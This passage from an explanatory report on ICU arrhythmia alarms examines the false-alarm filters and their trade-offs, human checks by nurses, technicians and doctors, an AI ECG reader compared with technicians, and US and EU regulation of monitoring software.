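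The physical model may matter less than the score suggests. Only 36% of the recordings include arterial pressure, and the error in the predicted pressure fell by just 2–3% during training. A version that learned to predict the same waves without the physics scored 84.16. The 0.92-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation across training runs of the physical version (1.65). The researchers argue that the physical model still steers the network away from patterns caused by artifact.

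The score also fell more when the researchers replaced the oximeter's pulse wave with random noise (6.42 points) than when they removed it (4.85 points). A filter that relies on several signals therefore needs to detect when one of them has failed.

### How many true alarms the filters silence

In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, a second preprint from September 2026, Syed and Yasaei let the software keep an alarm, silence it, or leave it for someone to review. To limit how many true alarms are silenced, they choose the cutoff for silencing so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of the silenced alarms are true.

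The table compares this method with two other filters on the official VTaC test set, which has 137 true alarms and 345 false ones. The counts are calculated from the published percentages. The triage method's score treats alarms left for review as still sounding.

| Filter | True alarms silenced | False alarms silenced | Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier real-time filter | about 11 (8.0%) | about 295 (86%) | 80.1 |
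| Blood pressure model | about 6 (4.2%) | about 299 (87%) | 85.1 |
| Triage with a 5% limit | about 2 (1.5%) | about 258 (75%) | about 80 |

The triage method silences about a third as many true alarms as the blood pressure model, but it scores lower because it also leaves about 40 more false alarms. This is the same trade-off as between filters A and B, but with real data. When Syed and Yasaei instead set their classifier's cutoff to maximise the challenge score, it scores 83.33.

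The 5% limit applies to the share of silenced alarms that are true. The share of true alarms that the filter silences can be much higher, because the filter silences so many alarms. If 5% of the 260 silenced alarms had been true, the filter would have silenced 13 of the 137 true alarms, or nearly 10%. In a larger test, the method silenced 105 of 4,323 true alarms (2.4%) with a limit of 5% and 690 (16%) with a limit of 10%.

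The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, which is not quite true when several come from the same patient. A stricter limit of 2% could almost never be met with the number of labelled alarms available.

All these comparisons are based on few true alarms. Silencing one more of them would have lowered the blood pressure model's score by about 0.9 points. Syed and Yasaei claim only to match the best earlier filter, because its score falls within the margin of error they calculate for their own classifier.

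Some published results look better because the software had more information. *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of up to 0.973 on VTaC, but Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues classify its method as retrospective because it uses data from after the alarm. A monitor using this method would have to wait up to a minute before sounding.

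### Alarms that are true but useless

At UCSF, even a perfect false alarm filter would have left 1,405 true alarms, many of which needed no treatment. In *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2022) reviewed 69 papers on software for reducing alarm fatigue and found that most dealt with false alarms. They recommend more work on true alarms that need no action.

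Hu describes a method called SuperAlarm, which searches past records for groups of alarms that often occurred together before a cardiac or respiratory arrest but rarely in other patients. For example, an arrhythmia alarm together with a low blood pressure alarm is more likely to be true, and to need treatment, than either alone. The groups can also include abnormal laboratory results. Because SuperAlarm is meant to tell staff which patients are deteriorating, it adds a new kind of alert, and a hospital would still have to decide which existing alarms to silence.

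### Testing a filter on a ward

Datasets such as VTaC contain only alarms that a monitor raised, so a filter tested on them can discard real events but cannot recover events the monitor missed. If a monitor detects 94% of arrhythmias and a filter keeps 95.8% of the true alarms, together they detect about 90% of arrhythmias.

The VTaC recordings also lack detailed clinical information, so researchers cannot tell from them which of the silenced true alarms would have mattered. A filter could miss six short runs that needed no treatment without harming anyone, but one missed long episode could kill a patient. Long episodes are so rare that even a large study has few of them. The UCSF researchers found 12 episodes of ventricular tachycardia lasting 30 seconds or more in a month. A filter that kept all 12 could still silence up to 22% of such episodes (the upper 95% confidence limit, assuming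 the episodes are independent). To show that a filter silences fewer than 1%, researchers would need to test it on about 300 long episodes and find that it missed none.

Evidence from live use is scarce. Prasad and colleagues say their software still needs a prospective test, meaning one on new patients as the alarms occur. GE tested its newer monitor software on the stored UCSF recordings. The filter for implanted recorders ran in ordinary clinics in Scotland, but the researchers did not measure what happened to patients.

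Chromik and colleagues seem too confident in concluding that there is strong evidence that software can relieve alarm fatigue. They themselves note that alarm fatigue has no standard measure, that many of the studies were probably designed to show that the researchers' own solution worked, and that failed attempts are less likely to be published.

A hospital could begin by running a filter in the background while every alarm still sounds. Clinicians at the bedside would record which alarms were real and which needed treatment, and researchers would check which of them the filter would have silenced. Hu recommends a similar step, because clinicians who know the patient can judge an alarm better than someone who sees only the recording. If the filter passed this test, the hospital could randomly assign some wards to use it and compare their patient outcomes and response times with those of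 the other wards.

A live filter also needs access to the alarm before it sounds. Hu points out that software on a separate computer usually receives an alarm only after the monitor has sounded it, which is too late to prevent the noise for the nurse. The blood pressure model's calculation takes no more than four milliseconds on a graphics processor, but the monitor would have to hold each alarm until the filter returned a result, and sound it anyway if none came.

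## Who checks the alerts, and does the check catch errors?

People who check monitoring software catch its false alarms much more easily than the events it misses, because an alarm identifies the patient and the few seconds to examine. They find a missed event only if they look at the patient or the recording for some other reason. Bedside nurses, telemetry technicians, central monitoring units and doctors who review the computer's reading of an ECG do most of this checking.

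### The nurse at the bedside

Nurses have the best evidence for rejecting a false alarm because they can look at the patient. They can also notice a patient who looks grey and breathless while the monitor is silent.

But the nurse is with each patient for only a small part of the shift. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Technology Is Improving Accessibility to Patient Vitals*, nurses on its cardiac units typically have four or five patients each. A nurse manager there is testing a system that stores rhythm strips in the electronic record instead of printing them. He says it lets a nurse interpret the strips for all of these patients in about ten minutes and is more efficient than the paper process. But a strip shows only a short sample of the rhythm, so if a patient had 12 seconds of ventricular tachycardia at 3 a.m. and the monitor did not flag it, it will probably not be on the strip that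 the nurse reads at 7 a.m.

### The telemetry technician

A telemetry technician watches many patients' heart rhythms on screens and calls the nurse when one changes. The technician can catch a false alert for a stopped heart by seeing a heartbeat in another lead, or spot an arrhythmia that the software has not identified. But the technician usually can't see the patient, so if toothbrushing has distorted the signal in every lead on the screen, the technician may make the same mistake as the software. Only a call to the ward can then confirm what is happening.

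*Telemetry Tech*, Mercy Health's job advertisement for its hospital in Springfield, Ohio, lists technicians' duties as interpreting the monitors, reporting changes from a patient's usual rhythm and documenting data under a nurse's supervision. Applicants don't need an ECG qualification, but those hired must pass an ECG test within three attempts to keep the job. Technicians also do clerical work, fetch supplies, deliver specimens and collect blood from the laboratory. Nobody watches the screens during these errands unless a colleague takes over.

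There is little direct evidence that technicians improve patients' outcomes. In 1997, Marjorie Funk and colleagues compared more than 2,000 patients on a telemetry unit during periods with and without a dedicated monitor watcher and found no clear difference in most outcomes, including deaths. Few patients die on such units, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Both monitors and patients have also changed since then.

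### A dozen technicians for more than a thousand patients

Some hospitals have moved their technicians to a central monitoring unit, which may be in another building or another state. CommonSpirit, a hospital group, says that technicians in Phoenix, Arizona, have watched the heart rhythms of patients at its Saint Joseph Hospital since April 2023. The technicians notify the hospital's nurses when they detect an abnormality.

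Cleveland Clinic runs the best-documented unit. In the clinic's *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*, the unit's director, Daniel Cantillon, says that about a dozen technicians at a time cover 1,100 to 1,200 patients outside intensive care, or nearly 100 patients each. If technicians divided their time equally, each patient would get less than 40 seconds of attention per hour.

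The technicians therefore don't try to watch everyone. An algorithm calculates a risk score from three things:

- why the doctor put the patient on a monitor, since some conditions lead to cardiac emergencies more often than others
- how far the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen have moved from their own recent average
- the ordinary monitor alarms, which the hospital has weighted according to the clinical evidence for each type

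When the score reaches a threshold, the patient's tile on the screen turns red. The technician then opens the live ECG, the trends in vital signs and the laboratory results, and decides whether to call the nurse. If nobody answers, the call goes to the charge nurse and then to the nurse manager.

Cantillon, who invented the system, estimates that up to a third or even half of red tiles lead to a change in care, but that over 99% of traditional alarms need no action. Even if his estimates are off, a technician who can consult the chart and the trends has more evidence for rejecting a false alarm than one who sees only a tracing.

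The same arrangement gives the technician little chance to find a patient the algorithm has overlooked. For example, comparing patients with their own recent average could hide a slow deterioration. If the average covers the previous four hours and a patient's heart rate rises steadily from 80 to 104 beats a minute over a day, the rate is never more than about two beats above the average. Another part of the score might still turn the tile red, or the nurse might notice. Cleveland Clinic does not say what period its average covers.

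### What the Cleveland unit caught

The unit published results for its first 13 months, from March 2014 to April 2015, in the medical journal *JAMA*. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* reports that the unit monitored 99,048 patients in that period and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units. The table covers the patients who needed an emergency response team.

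| | Patients | Share of emergency calls |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency team called | 3,243 | 100% |
| Heart rate or rhythm changed in the hour before | 979 | 30% |
| Technicians detected the change and notified staff accurately | 772 | 24% |

The hospital reports a detection rate of 79% (772 of 979). This is a good measure of how well the technicians and their software detected changes in the heartbeat. It doesn't mean that the unit warned of 79% of emergencies, because in 70% of them the heart rate and rhythm had not changed in the preceding hour. Cantillon later said that the unit identified about 80% of deteriorating patients.

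The 772 accurate warnings also made up only about one in every 530 of the unit's notifications. Many of the others may have been useful, such as reports of a loose electrode. But a nurse who receives hundreds of calls for every emergency could learn to respond slowly to the technicians as well as to the monitors.

Technicians could also call the emergency team directly when they judged a patient to be in immediate danger. They did this for 105 patients, 27 of whom went into cardiac arrest. The team restored a heartbeat in 25 of the 27 (93%). Cantillon compares this with a national survival rate of about 24% for cardiac arrest in hospital, but the two figures measure different things, because a patient whose heart restarts may still die before leaving hospital. The 93% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 99%.

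The total number of arrests barely changed, from 126 in the 13 months before the unit opened to 122 in the 13 months after. During the same period the hospital stopped monitoring many low-risk patients, which cut the number on monitors by 15.5%. The results suggest that the hospital could monitor fewer patients without causing more arrests. To show that the unit saves lives, the hospital would need to compare survival among all 122 patients with survival among the earlier 126.

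St. Luke's, the Pennsylvania hospital group that uses the Epic Deterioration Index, relies on software even more heavily. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a nurse at a remote hub monitors three screens showing the status of all patients and receives an alert when a patient's score goes above 60. St. Luke's says that cardiac arrests fell 34% between 2022 and 2024 and survival after an arrest rose from 24% to 36%. These are the group's own before-and-after figures, so they can't show how much the nurse contributed.

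### The doctor who reviews the reading

A doctor who overreads a standard 12-lead ECG (reviews and corrects the computer's interpretation) has the same ten seconds of signal as the software, so they can find an arrhythmia that the printout omits as well as reject a false one. Whether they do depends on their skill, their time and how much the printout influences them. Doctors at Cedars-Sinai changed 31.3% of the computer's reports, whereas Swedish general practitioners left nearly half of the false computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter uncorrected.

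A portable recording is far too long to check this way. The heart beats 80,000 to 100,000 times a day, so a two-week recording contains more than a million beats. Software or a technician selects the parts that look abnormal, and the doctor receives a report with examples of them. The doctor can reject a false finding in the report but has no reason to search the rest of the recording for abnormalities that were missed.

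In some cases no doctor reads the ECG. The protocol for a British screening trial, *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, describes how iRhythm's neural network picked out possible arrhythmias in ECGs from patches that participants wore, and how the company's technicians reviewed them. The researchers in Oxford did not reread the ECGs, and the trial required no further test to confirm atrial fibrillation, although the participant's own doctor could order one.

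### Comparing technicians with an AI reader

The largest test of replacing technicians with AI used these portable recordings. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) compared technicians with DeepRhythmAI, a set of neural networks from the Polish company Medicalgorithmics. The recordings came from 14,606 patients and lasted 14 days on average. The 167 technicians had already analysed them during ordinary care, and the AI then analysed them separately.

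To decide who was right, panels of three cardiologists examined 5,235 events that the AI or the technicians had reported. The researchers focused on five "critical" arrhythmias. Complete heart block counted at any duration, but the other four had to last a minimum time. An arrhythmia counted as missed only if the AI or technician didn't report it anywhere in the recording. The table gives the results.

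| Critical arrhythmia | Found by AI | Found by technicians | AI reports that were true | Technician reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Other fast rhythm from above the ventricles, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
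| Asystole, 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| Average | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The AI missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. But it produced more false positives, 12 per 1,000 days of recording compared with 5 for the technicians.

The count of missed arrhythmias includes critical arrhythmias that the reader noticed but misnamed, while the count of false positives excludes them. If we exclude them from both counts, the AI missed 2.3 per 1,000 patients and the technicians missed 39.4. For every 1,000 patients with two-week recordings, replacing the technicians with the AI would then prevent about 37 missed diagnoses and add about 98 false positives, or between two and three false positives for each missed diagnosis prevented.

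Whether this is a good exchange depends on what happens to the false findings. Johnson and three co-authors argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Direct-To-Physician Reporting of Ambulatory Electrocardiography*, a blog post about the study, that a cardiologist can correct a false positive, whereas nobody may ever discover a missed arrhythmia. The argument is strong if the cardiologist has time to check every finding. It is weaker for ventricular tachycardia, because nearly three out of four AI reports of it were false, and a doctor who rejects most of these reports may become quicker to reject the true ones.

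Both the AI and the technicians probably missed more arrhythmias than the study counted, because the cardiologists examined only events that one or the other had reported. The AI's 100% for asystole means that it reported every confirmed case among those events, not necessarily every case in the recordings. But its lead over the technicians is too large for this problem to explain easily.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that doctors could safely rely on the AI without a technician. They point out that its average results exceed a benchmark from guidelines on a blood test for heart damage, which requires at least 99% of negative results and 70% of positive results to be correct. But the technicians also met this benchmark, with 99.1% and 82.7%. For ventricular tachycardia, asystole and complete heart block, fewer than 70% of the AI's positive results were correct.

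Swedish public and charitable bodies funded the study, according to Lund University, where the lead author works. She has received consulting fees from Medicalgorithmics, which built the AI and employed some of the authors. The cardiologists' panels are some protection against bias, but a test by researchers without ties to the company would be more convincing.

In an earlier comparison, *Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks*, a doctor analysed every recording. Cardiologists using AI software and specialists using conventional software analysed the same 1,000 one-day recordings. The cardiologists using AI detected 98% of atrial fibrillation, compared with 91% for the specialists using conventional software, but their specificity was slightly lower (98% compared with 100%). They also detected fewer pauses (95% compared with 100%).

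Neither study compares the AI alone with the arrangement used in the AMALFI trial, where a technician checks the AI's findings. Technicians could remove many false reports of ventricular tachycardia before they reached a doctor. They might also remove some true ones, since they found only 64.4% of the real episodes on their own. Until someone tests this combination, the case for using the AI as the first reader is much stronger than the case for having no technician.

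The results also don't transfer directly to a hospital ward. DeepRhythmAI analysed finished recordings, while a ward technician has to recognise an emergency within seconds, reach a nurse by phone and make sure someone reattaches a loose electrode.

### The decision in Springfield

In November 2026, Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center, the hospital that had advertised for telemetry technicians, decided to phase out the role. *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the *Springfield News-Sun*, reports that dozens of technicians will lose their jobs.

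The hospital says it is "upgrading patient monitoring technology" to bring critical information closer to the bedside and support more responsive care. According to the *News-Sun*, the new technology will send real-time patient data directly to caregivers. Wilkins calls the replacement AI, but the hospital does not use that term in the statements he quotes. A representative of the technicians' union, SEIU District 1199, told a local television station that the union was meeting administrators to "determine next steps" for the affected workers.

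The new technology could replace part of the technicians' work if it filters alarms or detects arrhythmias that the old monitors missed. But if it only sends the existing alarms to nurses' phones, it removes a check without replacing it.

Suppose a nurse has five patients whose monitors produce 100 alarms in a shift. A technician dismisses 90 of them and calls the nurse about the other ten. Without the technician, all 100 would go to the nurse. If each takes a minute to check, the nurse would spend an extra 90 minutes on alarms, and would probably respond to some late or not at all. But the nurse would be alerted to a real emergency without waiting for a technician to notice it and call. The hospital could find out which effect is larger by measuring response times before and after removing the technician.

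A local resident who had spoken to several nurses wrote on the television station's Facebook page that the decision would mean more work for nurses. The nurses would also need someone to take over the technicians' errands and clerical work.

### What nurses report about AI tools

The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organisation critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) in the same month. Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses and examined three products, one of which monitors patients. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

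The report opens with the night shift of "Susan", a fictional nurse Wells and Park based on the experiences of real nurses. While she is checking one patient, a virtual nurse sends an alert telling her to go to another who is at risk of falling. Susan never learns the virtual nurse's name or location. She has no obvious way to report that an alert is wrong, and the virtual nurse may not know if her first patient is more urgent.

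Susan also spends a week looking for someone with the authority to override an AI system, but this system handles shift schedules, not clinical alerts, so her story is weak evidence that nurses can't override a false alarm. The focus groups can show what kinds of problems nurses meet, but not how common they are. Wells and Park also set out to challenge the industry's claims. In July 2026 the news organisation The Markup published similar complaints from nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they feel pressure to put speed before compassion.

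### What a check needs in order to work

A checker needs evidence that is independent of the software's mistake. The nurse can look at the patient, and Cleveland's technicians can open the chart. Someone who sees only the two noisy leads that misled the software has little chance of doing better. The automation bias experiments suggest that a doctor who reads the printed diagnosis before the tracing also judges the tracing less independently.

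The checker also needs enough time to use that evidence. Doubling the number of patients per technician, as Cleveland Clinic says its unit did, may be safe if the algorithm flags the patients who need attention. But it also halves the time a technician could spend on each patient the algorithm doesn't flag, so the hospital depends more on the algorithm not missing anyone.

Checking alerts helps only if the checker can act on the errors they find. Cleveland's technicians may call the emergency team themselves, whereas the Springfield advertisement tells technicians to escalate problems through the chain of command. Nurses also need the authority to delay answering an alert. If a hospital's rules require a nurse to answer every remote alert at once, she can't choose to stay with a sicker patient. A law or policy that requires human oversight achieves little if the person responsible has no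 time or power to disagree.

Finally, people need to learn about their mistakes, which is hardest when they miss an event. A nurse who responds to a false alarm discovers the error on arrival, but a technician who overlooks an arrhythmia may never hear of it. Cleveland Clinic could calculate its 79% figure because it started from the emergency calls and checked whether the technicians had given a warning. Any hospital with a monitoring unit could do the same and show its technicians the cases they missed.

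This method finds only the missed events that end in an emergency. A missed episode of atrial fibrillation may cause a stroke months later that nobody connects with the recording. To find such errors, a monitoring service would have to reread complete recordings that had raised no concern. If an AI misses a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, the service would have to reread the recordings of about 940 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one miss. The technicians rereading them might also overlook the arrhythmia.

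## What do regulators and accreditors require?

To sell a heart monitor in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that its software reads stored recordings accurately. Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital that buys the monitor generally has to measure how many of its alarms are false on a real ward. Starting in August 2028, the European Union will require makers of AI-based devices to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

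### Why software that reads a signal is a medical device

Under US law, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised twice in January 2026, sets out four conditions for the exemption. The software must meet all of them:

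- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system such as ECG electrodes.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a practice guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

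The first condition excludes any software that reads an ECG. For example, if a doctor has diagnosed atrial fibrillation from a portable recording, software that uses the diagnosis to list possible treatments can be exempt. But software is a device if it analyses even five consecutive intervals between heartbeats from that recording and suggests further tests because they look irregular.

The practical reason for this distinction is that a doctor can compare a list of treatments with the guideline it came from, but can't easily retrace how software turned thousands of voltages into a diagnosis.

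The FDA also takes into account automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. It therefore treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth condition, however well the software explains its output. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate.

### An arrhythmia alarm, a deterioration score and a smartwatch

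The table applies the guidance to three kinds of alert.

| Alert | Does it analyse a signal or pattern? | Who receives it? | Is it a device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside arrhythmia alarm | Yes, the ECG | Clinicians | Yes |
| Deterioration score with an urgent alert | Depends on how often the measurements are taken | Clinicians | Yes, because of the urgency |
| Smartwatch notification of possible atrial fibrillation | Yes, the pulse wave | The wearer | Yes |

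The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts a clinician when a patient is getting worse. A deterioration score based on vital signs that nurses take a few times a day might meet the first condition, because the FDA does not generally regard occasional measurements as a pattern. But software that sends alerts calling for immediate action still fails the third or fourth condition. The automatic calls to rapid response teams in New Jersey seem to fit this description, although the FDA's examples describe types of software, not named products.

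The FDA is more lenient with software that predicts further ahead. It does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency does not say where the limit lies between these two cases.

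Smartwatches can also avoid regulation if the manufacturer words the notification carefully. In January 2026 the FDA revised its policy on "general wellness" products, which don't need its clearance. As Gonzalez and Newberger explain, these products may now estimate things like blood pressure, oxygen saturation and heart rate variability. They may also tell the wearer that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but they may not call a reading abnormal or use a clinical threshold.

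Two watches with the same sensor could therefore come under different rules. A watch that reports signs of atrial fibrillation is a medical device, while one that reports readings outside a "wellness" range might not be, even though its alerts could lead just as many healthy people to see their doctors.

### What clearance tests

Arrhythmia alarms are in class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. The manufacturer submits a 510(k) notification to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In *Arrhythmia Detector and Alarm* (2003), the FDA expects the manufacturer to compare the two products' technology, intended patients and alarms, and to explain why any differences do not make the new one less safe or effective.

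The manufacturer tests the product against technical standards. EC13 covers cardiac monitors and their alarms for life-threatening arrhythmias, including the smallest QRS complex a monitor should count. EC57 sets out how to test the software that detects and classifies heartbeats. The FDA recommends using at least two collections of recordings, with rhythms labelled by at least three cardiologists, and not testing the software on the collection used to develop it. The manufacturer reports sensitivity and specificity.

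PhysioNet lists the five collections that EC57 and a related standard for portable recorders require. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Collection | Recordings | Length of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Heart Association | 80 | 35 minutes | 47 hours |
| MIT-BIH | 48 | 30 minutes | 24 hours |
| European ST-T | 90 | 2 hours | 180 hours |
| Noise Stress Test | 12 | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
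| Creighton University | 35 | 8 minutes | 5 hours |

Together they contain about 260 hours, roughly 0.5% of what the UCSF researchers recorded in a month. The first four come from portable recorders, not bedside monitors. PhysioNet warns that it is risky to use results on these recordings to predict how a device will perform in practice.

Standard recordings are useful because they include dangerous rhythms that a hospital might rarely see and let the FDA compare products on the same data. If each manufacturer tested its monitor on a ward it chose, a monitor would look better if the patients there happened to lie still.

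In its guidance, the FDA says most arrhythmia alarms do not need a clinical study, though it may ask for one if the design or technology differs from that of products already on the market. The health risks it lists include misclassified arrhythmias, wrongly detected pacemaker pulses and the loss of an alarm, but not alarm fatigue. The FDA also does not ask in this guidance for the share of alarms that are false on a ward.

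### Why a good test result can hide a high false alarm share

Wang, an engineer at Philips, criticised these tests in a 2013 paper, *Proposed New Requirements for Testing and Reporting Performance Results of Arrhythmia Detection*. He notes that premature ventricular beats make up 8.4% of all beats, or 382 an hour, in the American Heart Association and MIT-BIH recordings he used. Most hospital patients have far fewer. The next table shows how this difference affects the results of software with 95% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity. The first row is calculated with his formula, and the others are his figures.

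| Premature ventricular beats per hour | Share of the software's detections that are true |
|---|---|
| 382, as in the test recordings | 98% |
| 50 | 85% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 1 | 10% |

A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report that 98% of detections in testing were correct, even though most would be wrong for a patient with one premature beat an hour. At about 100,000 heartbeats a day, the software would wrongly label about 200 of each patient's normal beats daily, but not every wrong label sets off an alarm.

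Wang proposed that manufacturers report the number of false detections per patient per day, and the share of detections that would be true at 50, 10 and 1 premature beats an hour. Manufacturers could calculate both from existing recordings. He left out the six recordings from patients with pacemakers, so his company's results don't cover these patients, who accounted for many of the false alarms at UCSF.

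AAMI's standard, *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement*, does not seem to have adopted his proposals. Its latest edition (2012) predates his paper, and the standards body reaffirmed that edition in 2020.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU regulates monitors under its medical device law, and the AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Devices that need this assessment include software that monitors vital signs when a change in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* concludes that the high-risk rules cover most AI-enabled medical devices.

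A neural network that raises arrhythmia alarms would therefore be high-risk, but older monitoring software may not count as AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Most of the false alarms in the hospital studies came from software closer to this rule-based kind, which would still have to meet medical device law.

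Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system safely

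The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't limit how many patients one person may oversee. Being aware of automation bias may not prevent it. A manufacturer could satisfy much of Article 14 by providing clear instructions and an override button, without showing that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

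In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. The date for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. For AI systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in employment or education, the new date is 2 December 2027. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a few medical devices may fall into this group.

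Medical device manufacturers must comply with both the AI Act and device law, but they can do so in a single assessment, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus pharma AI medical device compliance*. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted to move medical devices to a part of the Act under which the high-risk requirements would reach manufacturers only through device law. The final amendment did not include this change. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the European Commission had proposed the same move in a separate package in December 2025. If legislators adopted that package, the high-risk requirements would apply only through device law.

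### What hospitals must do about alarms

The Joint Commission made alarm safety a condition of accreditation after its 2013 alert about alarm fatigue. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released* describes two phases. From January 2014, hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms. From January 2016, they also had to put alarm management policies into practice.

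The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, now include the requirement. A hospital must choose which alarms to manage, taking into account the risk to patients, its own incidents, and whether an alarm only adds to noise and fatigue. It must then have written policies covering suitable alarm settings, who may change or switch off an alarm and when, who responds, and checks that each alarm works and that staff can detect it.

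These policies address several of the failures at Massachusetts General Hospital, including the switched-off arrhythmia alarms. But a hospital can comply without counting its alarms, checking how many are false or timing how quickly staff respond. A separate goal requires written criteria for recognising a deteriorating patient, and a hospital can meet it with or without a predictive score.

There is little direct evidence that the alarm requirement has made patients safer. It applied to all accredited hospitals from the same dates, so there was no obvious comparison group. Some hospitals have greatly reduced their alarms since 2014, but they might have done so without the requirement. At Maimonides, most alarms were false even though the hospital was following a protocol to reduce them. A fall in reported alarm deaths would not prove that the requirement worked, because so many incidents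 go unreported.

### What incident reports and recalls reveal

FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle*, a public database, lists 13,975 incident reports from 2021 to early 2026 about bedside monitors with arrhythmia alarms. The most common problem, with 2,304 reports, was an alarm that made no sound. Communication failures accounted for another 881. None of the listed categories is specifically for false alarms, though "defective alarm", with 755 reports, may include some.

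That total covers every kind of problem over about five years, and it is only about a quarter higher than the number of false alarms the UCSF researchers found in one month.

Nurses have little reason to report a false alarm that harmed nobody. According to RecallCheck, a website that tracks recalls, US health care facilities must report device-related deaths and serious injuries, while patients may report problems voluntarily. The Joint Commission only encourages hospitals to join voluntary reporting programmes. Staff are even less likely to report missed events, because they may never learn that the monitor failed to detect an arrhythmia.

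The number of reports rose from 1,470 in 2022 to 3,813 in 2025, but this doesn't establish whether monitors are getting worse, because hospitals may have bought more monitors or reported more often, and a single widespread fault can generate many reports. The database lists 185 reports of cardiac arrest and 16 of death, but these categories don't give a reliable count of deaths because a report of cardiac arrest doesn't show whether the patient survived.

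Recalls provide better information about particular faults. The same database lists 43 recalls for these monitors, all in the middle of three severity classes. A recall can lead to a correction in every hospital that uses a product, and the iRhythm and Philips cases revealed lost alerts that individual doctors could not have traced. But a recall usually requires an identifiable defect, and when toothbrushing sets off a ventricular tachycardia alarm, the monitor may be working as designed.

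### Would stricter rules help?

One argument for stricter rules is that manufacturers already know how to measure false alarms. A hospital choosing between two monitors would benefit from knowing how many false alarms each produces per patient per day. Without these figures, manufacturers have less reason to compete on reducing false alarms.

Some lawyers also worry that the FDA is becoming too lenient. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency issued the January 2026 revisions without asking for public comment, and question whether it has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. They argue that software that offers risk scores or likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated it.

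Critics argue that stricter rules keep useful software from patients. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate's health committee was among those who thought the FDA's 2022 guidance held back decision support tools. In Europe, the industry association MedTech Europe, which publishes the *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, had asked for the postponement to 2028.

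For arrhythmia alarms, the existing rules may favour old designs. A manufacturer can usually avoid a clinical study if it makes small changes to familiar software, but may have to conduct one if it uses a new method. If the FDA demanded more evidence only from new products, it would delay better software while the monitors already on wards kept producing false alarms.

The wait would depend on what the FDA asked for. The UCSF researchers estimated the share of false alarms from a month of recordings, although judging the alarms took longer. But showing that a filter silences fewer than 1% of long episodes of ventricular tachycardia would require about 300 such episodes. Collecting them would take 25 months in the same five units, or one month in 25 similar hospitals.

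The FDA could therefore ask manufacturers to measure what share of alarms are false on a few wards before they sell new monitoring software, and require them to look for missed events after it is on sale. It could require the same measurement for monitors already in use, so that new software would not face a stricter test than the software it replaces.
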